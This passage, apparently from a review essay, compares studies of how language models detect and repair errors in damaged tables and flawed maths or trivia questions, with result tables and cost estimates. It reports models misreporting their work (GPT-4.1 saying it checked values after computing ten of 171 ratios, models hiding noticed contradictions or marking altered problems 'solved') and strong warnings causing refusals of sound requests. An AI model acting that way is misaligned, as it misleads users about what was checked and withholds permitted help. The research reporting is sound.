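| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 46.3 |

All three models did better when the errors were at the bottom of the table and when they were close together, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero for each of the six differences. Errors did the most harm at the top. MiniMax's entire gain came when the block of errors moved from the first fifth of the table to the second, as did about two-thirds of Qwen's.

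Nobody knows why the answers stay wrong. Zhang and colleagues had access to the models only through their providers' services, so they couldn't examine the models' internals. One possible explanation is that a language model processes a table in order, so it reads the first rows before it has seen what normal values in each column look like. It can refer back to those rows later, but may not do so reliably.

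When the errors were spread out, the average share of critical rows that Qwen found fell only from 81.8% to 77.0%, but its complete discovery rate fell by 16 percentage points. This suggests that the model usually still recognised the kind of error but missed one or two instances of it. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a very simple error. They blanked three cells in each of 41 tables from WikiSQL, another public collection, and asked two smaller Qwen models to find them. Qwen-Turbo found all three in 80.5% of trials when the blanks were close together and in 48.0% when they were far apart.

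Code seems to reduce these effects, as expected, since a program applies the same test to every row. With a sandbox, moving the errors from top to bottom raised complete discovery by only 3 to 7 points, and spreading them out lowered it by 2 to 4. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Code also raised GPT-5 Mini's overall rate, from around 55% to around 72% in the position experiment. MiniMax did worse with code, partly because 207 of its 900 submissions were invalid and counted as failures.

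Even with the help of code, a model whose only job was to find errors missed one or more of them in at least a quarter of the trials. Zhang and colleagues then built a workflow that inspects several shuffled copies of a table, so that no row is always at the top.

### Telling the model where the errors are

If detection were the main problem, pointing out the errors should fix most of the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 154 damaged tables from *RADAR*. Two annotators examined each table independently, identified the critical cells and decided how to repair them, and one of the researchers checked the results and settled disagreements. The models then answered each question from three versions of the table:

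- the original damaged table;
- the same table with a verified ERROR tag around each critical cell, and a notice to correct each value or exclude its row;
- a table with the reviewers' repairs already made, and a notice that the model should treat it as final.

The results, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows.

| Model | Code sandbox | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
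| Qwen Plus | no | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | no | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen Plus | yes | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | yes | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

When models couldn't run code, marking the errors changed accuracy by -3.9 to +3.9 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. When they could, it raised accuracy by 8.4 to 11.0 points. Zhang and colleagues call these gains statistically uncertain because all three intervals include or touch zero, though those for Qwen (0.0 to 19.5) and MiniMax (-0.6 to 16.8) barely do. Marking probably helps models that can run code, by about ten points.

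Repairing the tables helped far more than marking did. With code, repair raised accuracy by a further 39.0 to 59.1 points, and the intervals are far from zero. Marking accounted for between an eighth and just over a fifth of the total accuracy gain from the original tables to the repaired ones.

### How much of the gap is a repair problem?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing where the errors are is not enough, and that handling them is a substantial, separate difficulty. The first claim is hard to dispute, because with code, all three models got at least four in ten answers wrong even when they were given the verified location of every error that mattered. It is less clear how large the difficulty of handling the errors is.

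A repaired table is almost guaranteed to give the reference answer, because *RADAR* defines that answer as the result of the calculation on a recovered table, and the reviewers checked their own repairs against it. A model with a repaired table and a sandbox only has to run an ordinary calculation, so a score of 93% to 98% is expected. The score shows that the models can do the calculation and that the reviewers' repairs match the benchmark's. It is an upper limit, and nobody should expect any instruction to reach it.

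The order of the comparison also makes repair look worse than it is. Suppose a model finds the errors in half of all tables and correctly repairs half of the tables whose errors it knows about. It will answer 25% of the questions correctly. Marking all the errors for the model raises that to 50%, and then repairing all the tables for it raises it to 100%. The second gain is twice as large as the first, although the model is equally bad at finding errors and repairing them.

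The real figures can be read the same way. With code and marked errors, Qwen Plus reached 58% of its score on repaired tables (56.5 / 98.1), which roughly measures how often it repairs marked errors correctly. Without the marks, it reached 83% of its marked score (46.8 / 56.5), which roughly measures how well it finds errors. The corresponding figures are 60% and 81% for GPT-5 Mini, and 36% and 75% for MiniMax. By these measures, repair is still the weaker skill in all three models, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of 10 points with 40 or more suggests.

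The low scores without code have another cause, which is that the models can't reliably add up a long column in text. Even on repaired tables, Qwen Plus got only 29.2% of the questions right and GPT-5 Mini 37.0%, so most of their wrong answers would have been wrong whether or not the errors were fixed. Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4.1, which answered 17.0% of the questions about clean tables correctly without code. The models they tested without code tended to work through a table row by row, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on tables of about 16,000 tokens. With code, accuracy stayed fairly stable as tables grew. For a model in this position, a code sandbox is worth trying before a checking instruction.

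Zhang and colleagues kept *RADAR*'s system prompt in all three conditions, so even in the "original" condition the model had been given the list of five kinds of error and advised to correct or discard bad data. The gain of about ten points therefore measures what verified error locations add to a general warning. It doesn't measure the effect of the warning itself, and the gain over a prompt with no warning could well be larger.

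The notices and tags may also have affected the results. In a sandbox, a tag turns a number into text. A common line of code for converting a column to numbers would turn each tagged cell into a blank, which the program would then leave out of the calculation. That is harmless if the row should be dropped, but it loses the correct answer if the value was recoverable. The repaired table also has a notice instructing the model to make no further changes, which protects against over-correction. The other two conditions lack this protection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the notice's effect, which they could do by supplying repaired tables without it.

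### When the model's own list is complete

Another result does not involve the tags. The workflow with several inspections puts the model's findings in a separate list and leaves the table unchanged. For 111 of the 141 tables with at least one critical row, Qwen Plus's combined list contained every critical row. Given general guidance on when to edit, drop or leave a value, the model then answered 57 of the 111 questions about those tables correctly and 54 incorrectly. The split was 37 correct and 57 incorrect for GLM-4.5-Air, and 30 correct and 52 incorrect for MiniMax.

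Qwen did no worse on the other 30 tables, where its list had missed something, and got 16 of them right. This doesn't prove that a complete list is useless, because the two groups contain different tables and the final step gave the model another chance to inspect the whole table. GLM and MiniMax did clearly better when their lists were complete. Judging by Qwen's figures, though, finding more errors probably wouldn't have fixed many of its answers by itself.

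More detailed repair instructions helped. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen the same lists with specific rules for each kind of error, such as looking for other columns that determine a missing value before dropping the row. Correct answers on the 111 tables rose from 57 to 72, so part of Qwen's apparent inability to repair data was evidently a lack of instruction. Qwen still gave 39 wrong answers with a complete list and detailed rules.

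A smaller study found a gap between detecting errors and repairing them in data cleaning with no question to answer. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compared seven set-ups, five of them based on a language model, on financial, clinical and environmental data with planted errors. It scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The language-model set-up that detected errors best scored 0.421 but made no direct repairs. It was also the most cautious one, with a policy against changing values on weak evidence, so its result reflects a design choice as well as a limit on ability. A conventional program that profiled the data with fixed rules detected errors better than any of the language models, with an F1 of 0.561.

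### What happened when people repaired the inputs

Researchers knew before *RADAR* that better inputs give better outputs. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) used ToTTo, a public dataset for turning selected cells of a Wikipedia table into a sentence. They traced factual errors in sentences about politics to faults in the input, such as missing cells, column headings that were only a symbol, or several candidates' results in one cell. They then corrected the inputs by hand and reran the models.

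On 210 examples, factual errors fell from 134 to 51 (62%) for T5-base and from 95 to 41 (57%) for T5-large. Both models were trained for this one task, so they took only the table as input, with no instructions. On 40 difficult examples, errors fell by 52% for Llama 2 7B and 76% for Llama 2 13B, both of which received prompts.

The reduction somewhat overstates the improvement. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the 210 examples because a T5 model had made a mistake on them, so almost any change to the input had a chance of removing some errors. Some of the corrected outputs also left out facts that the input contained, which didn't count as an error.

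People found and repaired the errors in this study, so it is closer to Zhang and colleagues' repaired tables than to a test of a checking instruction. Many of the corrections also added information the model had never had. In one example, the input gave two vote shares for a proposed amendment in Minnesota, 53.84% and 46.16%, without the cells showing which was "yes" and which was "no". T5-base wrote that voters had approved the amendment. With the missing cells added, it correctly wrote that voters had rejected the amendment. A model told to check the original input could at best have pointed out that the shares had no labels.

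## Do longer or repeated checks work better, and what do they cost?

Repeated checks can help, mainly when each one presents the table differently and the model has detailed rules for repairing what it finds. Inspecting the same table five times in the same order, with only general repair advice, raised accuracy by about one point in the one experiment that tested this. Reasoning models often write most when they are failing, so a longer answer is not a reliable sign of better checking. Checking adds work to every question, so cleaning a frequently used table once can take much less work overall.

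### Five inspections, a repair turn and an answer

Zhang and colleagues had found that models overlook errors in certain parts of a table and mishandle errors they know about. Their workflow tries to deal with both problems:

1. A program makes five copies of the table and shuffles the rows of each at random. Every row keeps an identifying code.
2. The model inspects each copy in a separate conversation, without a code sandbox, and lists the rows with suspected errors that could affect the answer.
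3. A program matches the reports to the original rows and merges them into one list. A row stays on the list even if only one inspection reported it.
4. The model receives the original table, the question, the merged list and a set of repair rules, this time with a code sandbox. It has to spend its first turn on repairs. It checks each suspect row against the table, decides whether to edit it, drop it or leave it alone, and applies the changes to a working copy.
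5. The model then computes the answer from the working copy, with up to five more responses.

For most of the models, the program that merges the lists also deletes remarks that propose a repair, such as those containing "should be". This presumably prevents a bad guess in one inspection from determining the repair before the repair turn.

Zhang and colleagues compared the workflow with *RADAR*'s ordinary code agent, which works in a single conversation without separate inspections. They used 313 questions, most about damaged tables.

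| Model | Code agent | Workflow | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% | +18.5 | 11.9 to 25.6 |
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% | +10.9 | 5.3 to 16.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% | +8.3 | 2.9 to 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% | +8.0 | 2.9 to 12.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% | +3.8 | -2.5 to 9.8 |

The code agent's prompt already includes *RADAR*'s warning, a fairly detailed instruction to check the data, so these gains are in addition to any that the warning itself produces.

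MiniMax's gain looks large because the model did unusually badly as a code agent. It scored 44.4% with no sandbox, and the workflow beat that better baseline by only 6.7 points. GPT-5 Mini's result is hard to compare with the others because the model had a different inspection prompt and its workflow ran at low reasoning effort.

### Separating the ingredients

The workflow adds inspections, shuffling, a repair turn and detailed rules all at once. Zhang and colleagues varied most of these for Qwen Plus. Every row below except the one for the plain code agent includes the repair turn.

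| List of suspected errors | Repair guidance | Correct answers out of 313 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain code agent) | None beyond *RADAR*'s prompt | 169 | 54.0% |
| None | Detailed | 180 | 57.5% |
| Five inspections, same row order | General | 172 | 55.0% |
| Five inspections, shuffled | General | 183 | 58.5% |
| Five inspections, same row order | Detailed | 190 | 60.7% |
| Five inspections, shuffled | Detailed | 203 | 64.9% |

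Compared with the plain code agent, detailed guidance without a list produced 11 more correct answers, a list from shuffled inspections with general guidance produced 14 more, and that list with detailed guidance produced 34 more. The list and the detailed guidance each seem to work better with the other, which would make sense if finding errors and repairing them are separate difficulties, but the differences are too small to prove it.

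With detailed guidance in both cases, adding the list raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.3 points (95% interval 3.2 to 11.9), so the inspections almost certainly helped.

Shuffling greatly improved the inspections. Five inspections in the original order listed every critical row for 58.9% of the 141 tables that had any, while five shuffled inspections did so for 78.7%. Even two shuffled inspections, at 65.9%, did better than five in the original order.

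The unshuffled inspections may have added little partly because Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen at temperature 0. At that setting a model always chooses its most likely next token, so repeated runs on the same input tend to produce very similar output. A higher temperature might have made these inspections more varied and more useful. The experiment therefore shows that nearly identical checks add little, but not that shuffling is the only way to vary them.

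Answers improved much less than lists did. With detailed guidance, Qwen produced 28 more complete lists but only 13 more correct answers when shuffled inspections replaced the unshuffled ones. The change corrected 39 answers but made 26 correct ones wrong, and the interval for the net gain just includes zero (-0.3 to 9.0 points). Answer gains were 4.8 points for MiniMax and 1.3 for GLM, also with intervals that touch or include zero.

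Keeping every row that any of the five inspections reports seems better than requiring at least two to report it. Requiring two shortened Qwen's average list from ten rows to eight, but it also reduced the share of complete lists from 78.7% to 68.8%, and the model has to verify every entry anyway.

### Detailed repair rules are the cheapest improvement

The general guidance covers only when to edit, drop or leave a value, while the detailed guidance adds procedures. For example, before using other columns to recover a missing value, the model should test the relation between the columns on every row where all their values are present. For inconsistent formatting, it should look at all the patterns in a column before writing code to read them, so that the code doesn't silently turn values in unexpected formats into blanks. It should also submit a valid result immediately instead of deriving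 it again, which would have prevented o4-mini's mistake with the average number of nurses.

With the same list of suspected errors, replacing the general guidance with the detailed version raised Qwen's accuracy from 58.5% to 64.9%, a gain of 6.4 points (interval 1.6 to 11.2). This needed a longer prompt but no extra calls. It corrected 47 answers but made 27 correct ones wrong, so someone who tried both prompts on a dozen tables could easily conclude that the detailed one was worse.

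Half of the net gain came from tables with inconsistent formatting, where correct answers rose from 28 to 38. Correct answers also rose by five on tables with logical contradictions, five on tables with missing data, and three on tables with outliers. They fell by three on tables with bad values, even though the guidance has a long section on bad values.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one group of rules at a time:

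- Without the rules for recovering missing or invalid values, accuracy fell by 5.4 points (interval -11.3 to 0.0).
- Without the formatting rules, it fell by 4.2 points (-7.6 to -0.4).
- Without the checks on the model's own code and results, it fell by 1.9 points (-6.7 to 3.0).

Only the formatting rules clearly made a difference. The recovery rules probably did too, and their estimated effect is the largest of the three.

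Some of the rules seem to fit *RADAR* fairly closely. They mention annual and hourly rates, start and end times with durations, and ranks wrapped in text, which are relevant to *RADAR*'s tables on nurses' pay, taxi trips and races. Zhang and colleagues tested the guidance only on that benchmark, so it may help less elsewhere. A company could reasonably write similar rules for its own data.

### What the inspections cost

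The workflow uses five calls to inspect the data, one to repair it and up to five to answer the question, for a maximum of 11. *RADAR*'s code agent is limited to five calls per question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the additional cost but don't report token totals, prices or running times.

Gu and colleagues standardised the tables in this part of *RADAR* at about 8,000 tokens, so five inspections mean reading roughly 40,000 tokens of table for each question before any repair starts. With 1,565 inspections across all 313 questions, Qwen answered 23 more questions correctly than it did with the same guidance without a list. Each additional correct answer therefore took about 68 inspections, or more than half a million tokens of input. That may be worthwhile for a figure in a hospital report but excessive for a casual question about taxi fares.

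Adding inspections should increase the delay less than the cost. The inspections don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, and the user would wait for the slowest inspection and then the repair turn.

It is unclear how many inspections are worth buying. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen with none, one, three and five, always with detailed guidance.

| Inspections | Complete lists | Correct answers | Gain over the previous row, in points | 95% interval |
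|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 180 | | |
| 1 | 44.7% | 187 | +2.2 | -3.0 to 7.9 |
| 3 | 73.0% | 191 | +1.3 | -4.0 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 78.7% | 203 | +3.8 | -0.9 to 8.3 |

The interval for the whole step from no inspections to five excludes zero, but all the others include it. The lists improved most between one and three inspections, while the answers improved most between three and five, a mismatch that is probably due to chance. Someone on a budget could sensibly start with three inspections, but these data can't show that three is the best value.

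A tougher comparison would test inspections against a simpler method that costs the same, such as running the plain code agent several times and keeping the most common answer. The study's controls keep the number of inspections equal, but none tests whether inspections are the best use of the extra calls.

### Writing more is not the same as checking more

Gu and colleagues looked at the number of tokens each model wrote, including its reasoning, and found that the value of a longer output depended on whether the model could run code. Without code, models that wrote more generally scored higher on damaged tables. The relationship was loose, though. For example, o4-mini wrote less than o3-mini but scored higher.

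Much of this extra text is row-by-row arithmetic, so a table with twice as many rows needs roughly twice as much text. In one printed transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a table of actors' ages row by row and got the right answer despite planted outliers.

GPT-4.1 did less work when asked for the average charge per mile in a clean table of 171 taxi rides. It went through *RADAR*'s five kinds of error, showed that the components of the charge added up for three rides, and wrote that it had checked a few more and that all values matched. It then calculated ten of the 171 ratios, averaged them to get 6.80, and submitted 7.13 as its estimate for the whole table. A model can write a paragraph for every check in the prompt, as GPT-4.1 did here, without examining most of the data.

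When models wrote code, extra output brought smaller gains. General-purpose models performed fairly well compared with reasoning models that write much more, and raising o4-mini's thinking budget from low to medium to high helped less than one might expect. Output length also stayed roughly constant as tables grew, because a program of the same length can process 50 rows or 500.

In one DeepSeek-V3 transcript, a second check took more computation but added little information. The model wrote a program that stripped the text from film budgets and takings and computed an average return of 2.753. To verify this, it reran almost the same cleaning steps, along with some summary statistics, and got 2.753 again. The answer was correct, but if the cleaning steps had missed an error, the second run would very likely have missed it too.

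### Reasoning models and questions with no answer

The clearest evidence that length is a poor sign of careful checking comes from unanswerable questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems and measured how much models wrote. They also tested questions that were unanswerable from the start. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and produced thousands of tokens before answering 2.

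Their largest set has 582 school-level word problems, each with one number removed. The table shows the average reply length in tokens and the share of replies to the incomplete problems that identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

| Model | Complete problem | Incomplete problem | Ratio | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
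| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's output | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |

The non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o wrote no more when a fact was missing. The reasoning models wrote far more and, except for o1, noticed the gap less often or failed to act on it. Fan and colleagues put the increase at two to four times, which is about right for these problems but not for every case. On a small set of competition problems, o1's replies were only 1.7 times as long when a fact was missing, and o1-mini's were 1.1 times as long.

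Failure to notice that a problem may be unsolvable doesn't seem to be the main cause. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the reasoning step where the model first doubted that the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its replies, on average at about the second step, but its replies averaged 54 steps and most still ended in an answer. The model went back over the question, guessed what the user might have meant, and tried out assumptions.

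The 95.5% figure may overstate how often the model recognized that a fact was missing. Fan and colleagues report these rates only for unanswerable questions, and a model that habitually expresses doubt about whether it has enough information would also score highly. Measuring the same rate on complete problems would show how much of the doubt is a response to the missing fact.

Fan and colleagues also passed the habit on to a small Qwen model by training it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unanswerable formulas. The model then wrote longer answers to both complete and incomplete problems and declined to answer less often.

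These models are old, and newer ones may handle missing facts better, but a weaker form of the pattern persists in more recent models. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that reasoning models of various sizes typically wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong. Hard questions could cause both the long answers and the mistakes, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a long reply has been carefully checked.

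### The cost of the instruction alone is unmeasured

None of these studies measured how many tokens or seconds a checking instruction adds by itself, because none varied that part of the prompt.

The instruction to check the data adds very few tokens compared with an 8,000-token table. Its effect on the length of the reply matters more, but it is unclear whether replies get longer or shorter. An instruction to look for five kinds of error will probably lengthen the reply when the table is clean, as it seems to have done with GPT-4.1's five paragraphs. But if a question is missing a fact, allowing the model to stop and report the problem might save thousands of tokens of fruitless reasoning. Running the same questions with and without the instruction and counting the tokens could settle this, and Dutta and colleagues' paired prompts would be a good place to start.

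### Cleaning the table once

All the methods so far use extra computation to check the data again for each question. A model can instead write a cleaning program once, which then runs without the model. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *TABCLEAN*.

A person first corrects a sample of rows (110 to 369 in the tests). Several models then diagnose the errors in the sample, plan repairs and write a Python program. The system runs the program on the sample, compares each cell with the person's correction, and sends the mistakes back for another attempt. It keeps the version that scored best and applies it to the whole table.

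Each repair runs only under a certain condition. In a table of tax records, for example, the program changes a rate of "7.0" to "7" but leaves 1.95 alone, because it drops the decimal part only from whole numbers. The program also learns whatever convention the corrected sample contains, so here it strips the leading zeros from postal codes, changing 00627 to 627. American postal codes can begin with zeros, so this repair is right only because the benchmark's clean table stores them without leading zeros.

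The table below compares TabClean with IterClean, an earlier system in which a model detects, verifies and repairs values in repeated passes. F1 is for repairs, not detection, and token counts are in thousands.

| Data | Rows | TabClean tokens | IterClean tokens | TabClean F1 | IterClean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,000 | 663 | 7,298 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Literature screening | 1,000 | 737 | 1,311 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
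| Flights | 2,376 | 390 | 2,856 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 233 | 20,656 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Films | 7,390 | 364 | 15,440 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Tax | 200,000 | 33 | 123,894 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

TabClean's cost depends on how complicated the errors are and hardly at all on the size of the table. The tax table is the largest by far, but its errors are regular, so the program cost $0.08 in model calls and the whole process took under five minutes. IterClean's calls for the same table cost $93.49, and the next batch would require paying for new calls. On the literature data, TabClean cost more than IterClean, at $1.66 against $0.85, because it uses more expensive models for planning and coding.

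IterClean is a weak baseline because it repaired almost nothing correctly on four of the six tables. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the cost of calling a model repeatedly than about the best quality such a method could reach.

The prices also exclude the labour of correcting the sample by hand, which Wang and colleagues estimate takes one to two hours per dataset, compared with two to five minutes for the few rows that IterClean needs. For a small table that someone will use once, that labour costs more than the model calls it saves. Correcting fewer rows to save time is risky. With a random 1% sample, which gave the hospital table only ten corrected rows, F1 on that table fell from 0.87 to 0.13.

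The corrected sample also makes repeated revision safe. When Wang and colleagues used the latest version of the program instead of the best-scoring one, average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.85 because some later revisions undid earlier repairs. A model asked to recheck its own cleaning without such a sample has no comparable way to tell an improvement from a mistake.

For a table that people query regularly, cleaning it once probably takes fewer tokens than the five-inspection workflow. Building a cleaning program took between 33,000 and 737,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens a question, the inspections alone would reach even the largest of these totals within about 20 questions. The two studies used different tables and models, so this comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

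Cleaning once can't fully replace checks at question time, because it happens before the questions are known. On the flights data, TabClean had perfect precision but a recall of 0.68, for an F1 of 0.81, so it left about a third of the wrong cells unrepaired. The program must also keep every row, and it leaves a value alone when the evidence doesn't support a repair. A taxi fare of -1 with no recoverable true value would therefore stay in the table, and anyone calculating the average fare would still have to exclude it.

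Reusing a saved program has its own risk, because the data may change after someone has approved the program. The program will miss new kinds of errors, and if a column's meaning changes, a correct repair could become a wrong one. Wang and colleagues write that long-running systems need stronger checks for such changes before they reuse a saved program. Those checks could run once per batch, which would still take far less computation than inspecting the table again for every question.

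## Does it help to tell a model to check the premises of a problem?

Models report far more of the flaws in a problem when the prompt tells them to look. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2025, the average reporting rate of 15 models rose from 26% to 66%. Much newer models showed a similar rise in tests from 2026, but a strongly worded warning also made many of them reject sound requests.

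A damaged table often holds enough evidence to repair it, but a flawed word problem often doesn't. In one of Li and colleagues' problems, Timothy has three times as many pens as George in one sentence and twice as many in the next. George has 18 pens and Sarah has half as many as Timothy, so Sarah has either 27 or 18. Only the person who wrote the problem knows which is correct. A model can point out the contradiction and ask which was intended, or give both answers and explain what each one assumes. If it picks one without comment, the user may never learn about the contradiction.

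Missing facts cause the same difficulty, since nobody can work out a shop's takings without knowing its prices.

### Errors planted in mathematics problems

Li and colleagues started from sound problems at three levels: school word problems, questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, and harder problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They used GPT-4.1 to plant four kinds of flaw, with 100 problems for each kind at each level:

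- **A contradictory premise.** The problem gains a second version of a stated fact, as with Timothy's pens. The original fact stays in place.
- **A contradictory inference.** The new statement conflicts with something the reader has to work out. One problem implies that 240 cups cost $34,800 in total, and the added sentence gives the total as $28,800.
- **A flawed partial solution.** The user asks the model to finish a solution that contains a wrong step, such as 100 - 60 = 30.
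- **A distracting question.** The user shows a complete but wrong solution and asks about a different step. In one example, John can use 80% of a tree, but the solution uses 60%. The user asks only why the last step multiplies by 1.2.

The aware prompt added an instruction to "check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering" and report them. Another model, o3-mini, then judged whether each reply identified the planted flaw, not counting vague remarks that the problem seemed odd.

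A model did not pass the test if it corrected an error without mentioning it. In one partial solution, the user calculated a 20% discount on $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the correct figure, $15, and reached the right total, but it failed because it never mentioned the mistake. The scores therefore measure how often a model tells the user about a flaw rather than how often its final answer is right.

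The table shows ten of the 15 models. The reply lengths, in tokens, cover only the school-level problems.

| Model | Flaws reported, unaware | Flaws reported, aware | Length, sound problem | Length, flawed, unaware | Length, flawed, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 195 | 219 | 278 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 219 | 304 | 444 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% | 217 | 304 | 454 |
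| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 414 | 669 | 494 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 956 | 2,590 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% | 1,529 | 3,629 | 1,776 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 328 | 1,279 | 1,023 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 331 | 782 | 664 |

Every model gained at least 26 points, and o4-mini gained 70. GPT-5.4 gained only nine points on damaged tables, but this task is easier because the model only has to describe the flaw, while a table question requires it to repair the data and then calculate the answer.

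Li and colleagues break down the results by type of flaw only for the unaware prompt. Models did best on directly contradictory premises, where DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of the flaws. They did worse when they had to derive the contradiction, and worst on flawed partial solutions. They also reported fewer flaws in harder problems, with DeepSeek-V3's rate falling from about 48% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest. Without the same breakdown for the aware prompt, we can't tell whether the instruction helps models find hidden flaws or mainly makes them report obvious ones more often.

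The instruction's effect on reply length depended on the kind of model. When the prompt told them to check a flawed problem, all seven non-reasoning models wrote more, while seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less. DeepSeek-R1's replies shrank from 2,590 tokens to 1,014, hardly longer than its replies to sound problems. The instruction probably lets the model report the contradiction and stop. But Li and colleagues never gave the instruction with a sound problem, so it may not shorten replies for a user whose problems are mostly sound.

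### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

Some of the gain comes from models that had already noticed the flaw. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but she is also said to use 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning returned to this contradiction repeatedly before settling on 182 yards, but its answer to the user didn't mention the contradiction.

o4-mini did something similar with a campus whose student numbers double every month. The problem implies five doublings by the end of May, but it also gives a formula with three. The model's reasoning noted that there might be "a slight mix-up", and its answer used three doublings without comment.

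This would explain why o4-mini had the lowest rate of all 15 models with the unaware prompt and the second-highest with the aware prompt. It could evidently find most of the flaws but seldom reported them unless told to.

Models from 2026 still have a milder form of this habit. On the impossible mechanics problems of Yang and Wang, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, unlike DeepSeek-R1's answer about the yarn, but 11 of them answered a corrected problem and marked the original as "solved".

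An instruction to report flaws can help less when a model checks the premises but reaches the wrong conclusion. Sonnet 5 did this on 14 of the 30 impossible problems. For example, when a gauge reading contradicted the mechanics of a beam, the model took the reading as confirmation of its wrong solution.

### Everyday questions with mistakes in them

In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same pattern holds outside mathematics. They collected nearly 15,000 questions flawed by language errors, missing information, false facts or bad logic. One question asks which Shakespeare play ends with Frodo Baggins throwing the One Ring into Mount Doom. They mixed the flawed test questions with an equal number of sound trivia questions and gave the combined set to 13 models.

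The unaware prompt is just the question. One of the other prompts, which Zeng and colleagues call "chain of thought", is really a checking instruction. It begins "First, check if there are any mistakes in the question". If there are none, the model should answer. Otherwise, it should identify the error, correct it and help the user rephrase the question.

All 13 models detected errors better with this prompt. Their average F1 for detection rose from 47 to 75 out of 100. GPT-4o's score rose from 43.5 to 82.2, and Claude 3.5's from 64.0 to 83.2. Human graders who checked a tenth of the test data found a larger gain for GPT-4o, from 21.7 to 80.0.

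F1 takes false alarms into account but doesn't show how many there were. When half the questions are sound, a model that objected to every question would score 67. DeepSeek-V2-16B scored lower than that, at 62.9, even with the checking instruction. GPT-4o could have scored its 82.2 by finding 70% of the errors with no false alarms, or by finding all of them and also objecting to 43% of the sound questions. The study shows that the instruction makes models better at separating flawed questions from sound ones, but not how often it leads them to object to sound ones.

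The test also counts some sensible behaviour as failure. Without the instruction, GPT-4o scored 73.0 on false facts but only 6.5 on language errors such as "Whear can I find the histori". Most people who misspell a question just want it answered, so a model is usually right to ignore the mistake.

Correcting the question was harder than detecting the error. With the instruction, GPT-4o scored 60.8 for accurate corrections, 21 points below its detection score. When it was shown one worked example of an objection instead of the instruction, it scored slightly higher on detection (85.6) but much lower on correction (47.9). An example may work as well as an instruction if the only goal is to make the model object more often.

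### Contradictions that take work to find

A checking instruction can't help a model that lacks the ability to check. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models contradictory directions and distances between places on an invented map. They asked where one place lay relative to another and told the model to reply "INCONSISTENT" if it found a contradiction.

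All five models received the same explicit invitation to object. Over 380 trials, GPT-4o reported the contradiction 15% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, DeepSeek-R1 58%, o1-mini 91% and o4-mini 99%.

The models differed mainly in whether they could do the underlying task. To find the contradiction, a model has to follow a long chain of steps, such as five units east and two north, and notice that the positions conflict. It has little chance of noticing this if it can't work out the positions. On maps with a similar chain but no contradiction, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong, DeepSeek-R1 about 26% and o4-mini at most 3%.

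The test has no unaware prompt, and its reported results don't include how often models wrongly answered "INCONSISTENT" for a sound map. The trials may not be very varied. Twenty places have exactly 380 ordered pairs, so all the trials could come from a single map.

### Invented facts are harder to spot when they are useful

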